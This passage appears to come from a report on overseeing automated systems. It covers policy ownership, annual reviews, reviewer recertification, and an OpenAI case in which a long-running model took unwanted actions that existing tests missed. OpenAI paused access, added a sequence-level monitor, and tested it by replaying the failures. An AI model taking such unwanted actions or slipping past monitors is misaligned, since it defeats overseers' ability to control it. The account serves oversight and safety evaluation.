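Each policy needs one owner, even if several people advise. Fosset and colleagues want an oversight team to include a clinician, an engineer, a statistician, a regulatory specialist and a representative of patients or the community. Such a team can spot more problems than one person, but someone still has to be responsible for acting when the others are away or disagree.

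### Reviewing rules that have not changed

A fixed policy creates no change records, so its owner may not look at it for years, and the service can outgrow it, as Waymo's fleet did. The owner should therefore review every policy on a schedule, such as once a year, and after any major change in the service. The owner can repeat the original test on recent cases, check that reviewers can still handle a surge, and run the fallback to make sure it works. If the owner keeps the policy, they should record the reasons and the date of the next review.

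Reviewers' skills also need checking. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn that a credit analyst who has not exercised judgement for years can't meaningfully review an AI agent's decisions. They recommend measuring people's skill before automation begins, then having them practise on realistic cases and recertify periodically.

### Stopping first and revising afterwards

Sometimes an operator finds a problem that its approved plan doesn't cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes such a case. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model that works on its own for long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not revealed, and the company paused access.

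OpenAI then turned the failures it had observed into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of the model's actions instead of evaluating each one separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed.

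This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives no detection rate or false-positive rate. The replay used situations OpenAI already knew about when it designed the safeguards, so it is weak evidence about new kinds of failure. A few weeks of limited use also provide little evidence about rare failures. The pause still clearly helped because it stopped further harm from this model while OpenAI worked out what to change.

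OpenAI says it made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt users less often. Each adjustment could let through actions that the stricter version would have stopped, so it also needs to be tested by replaying the earlier failures.
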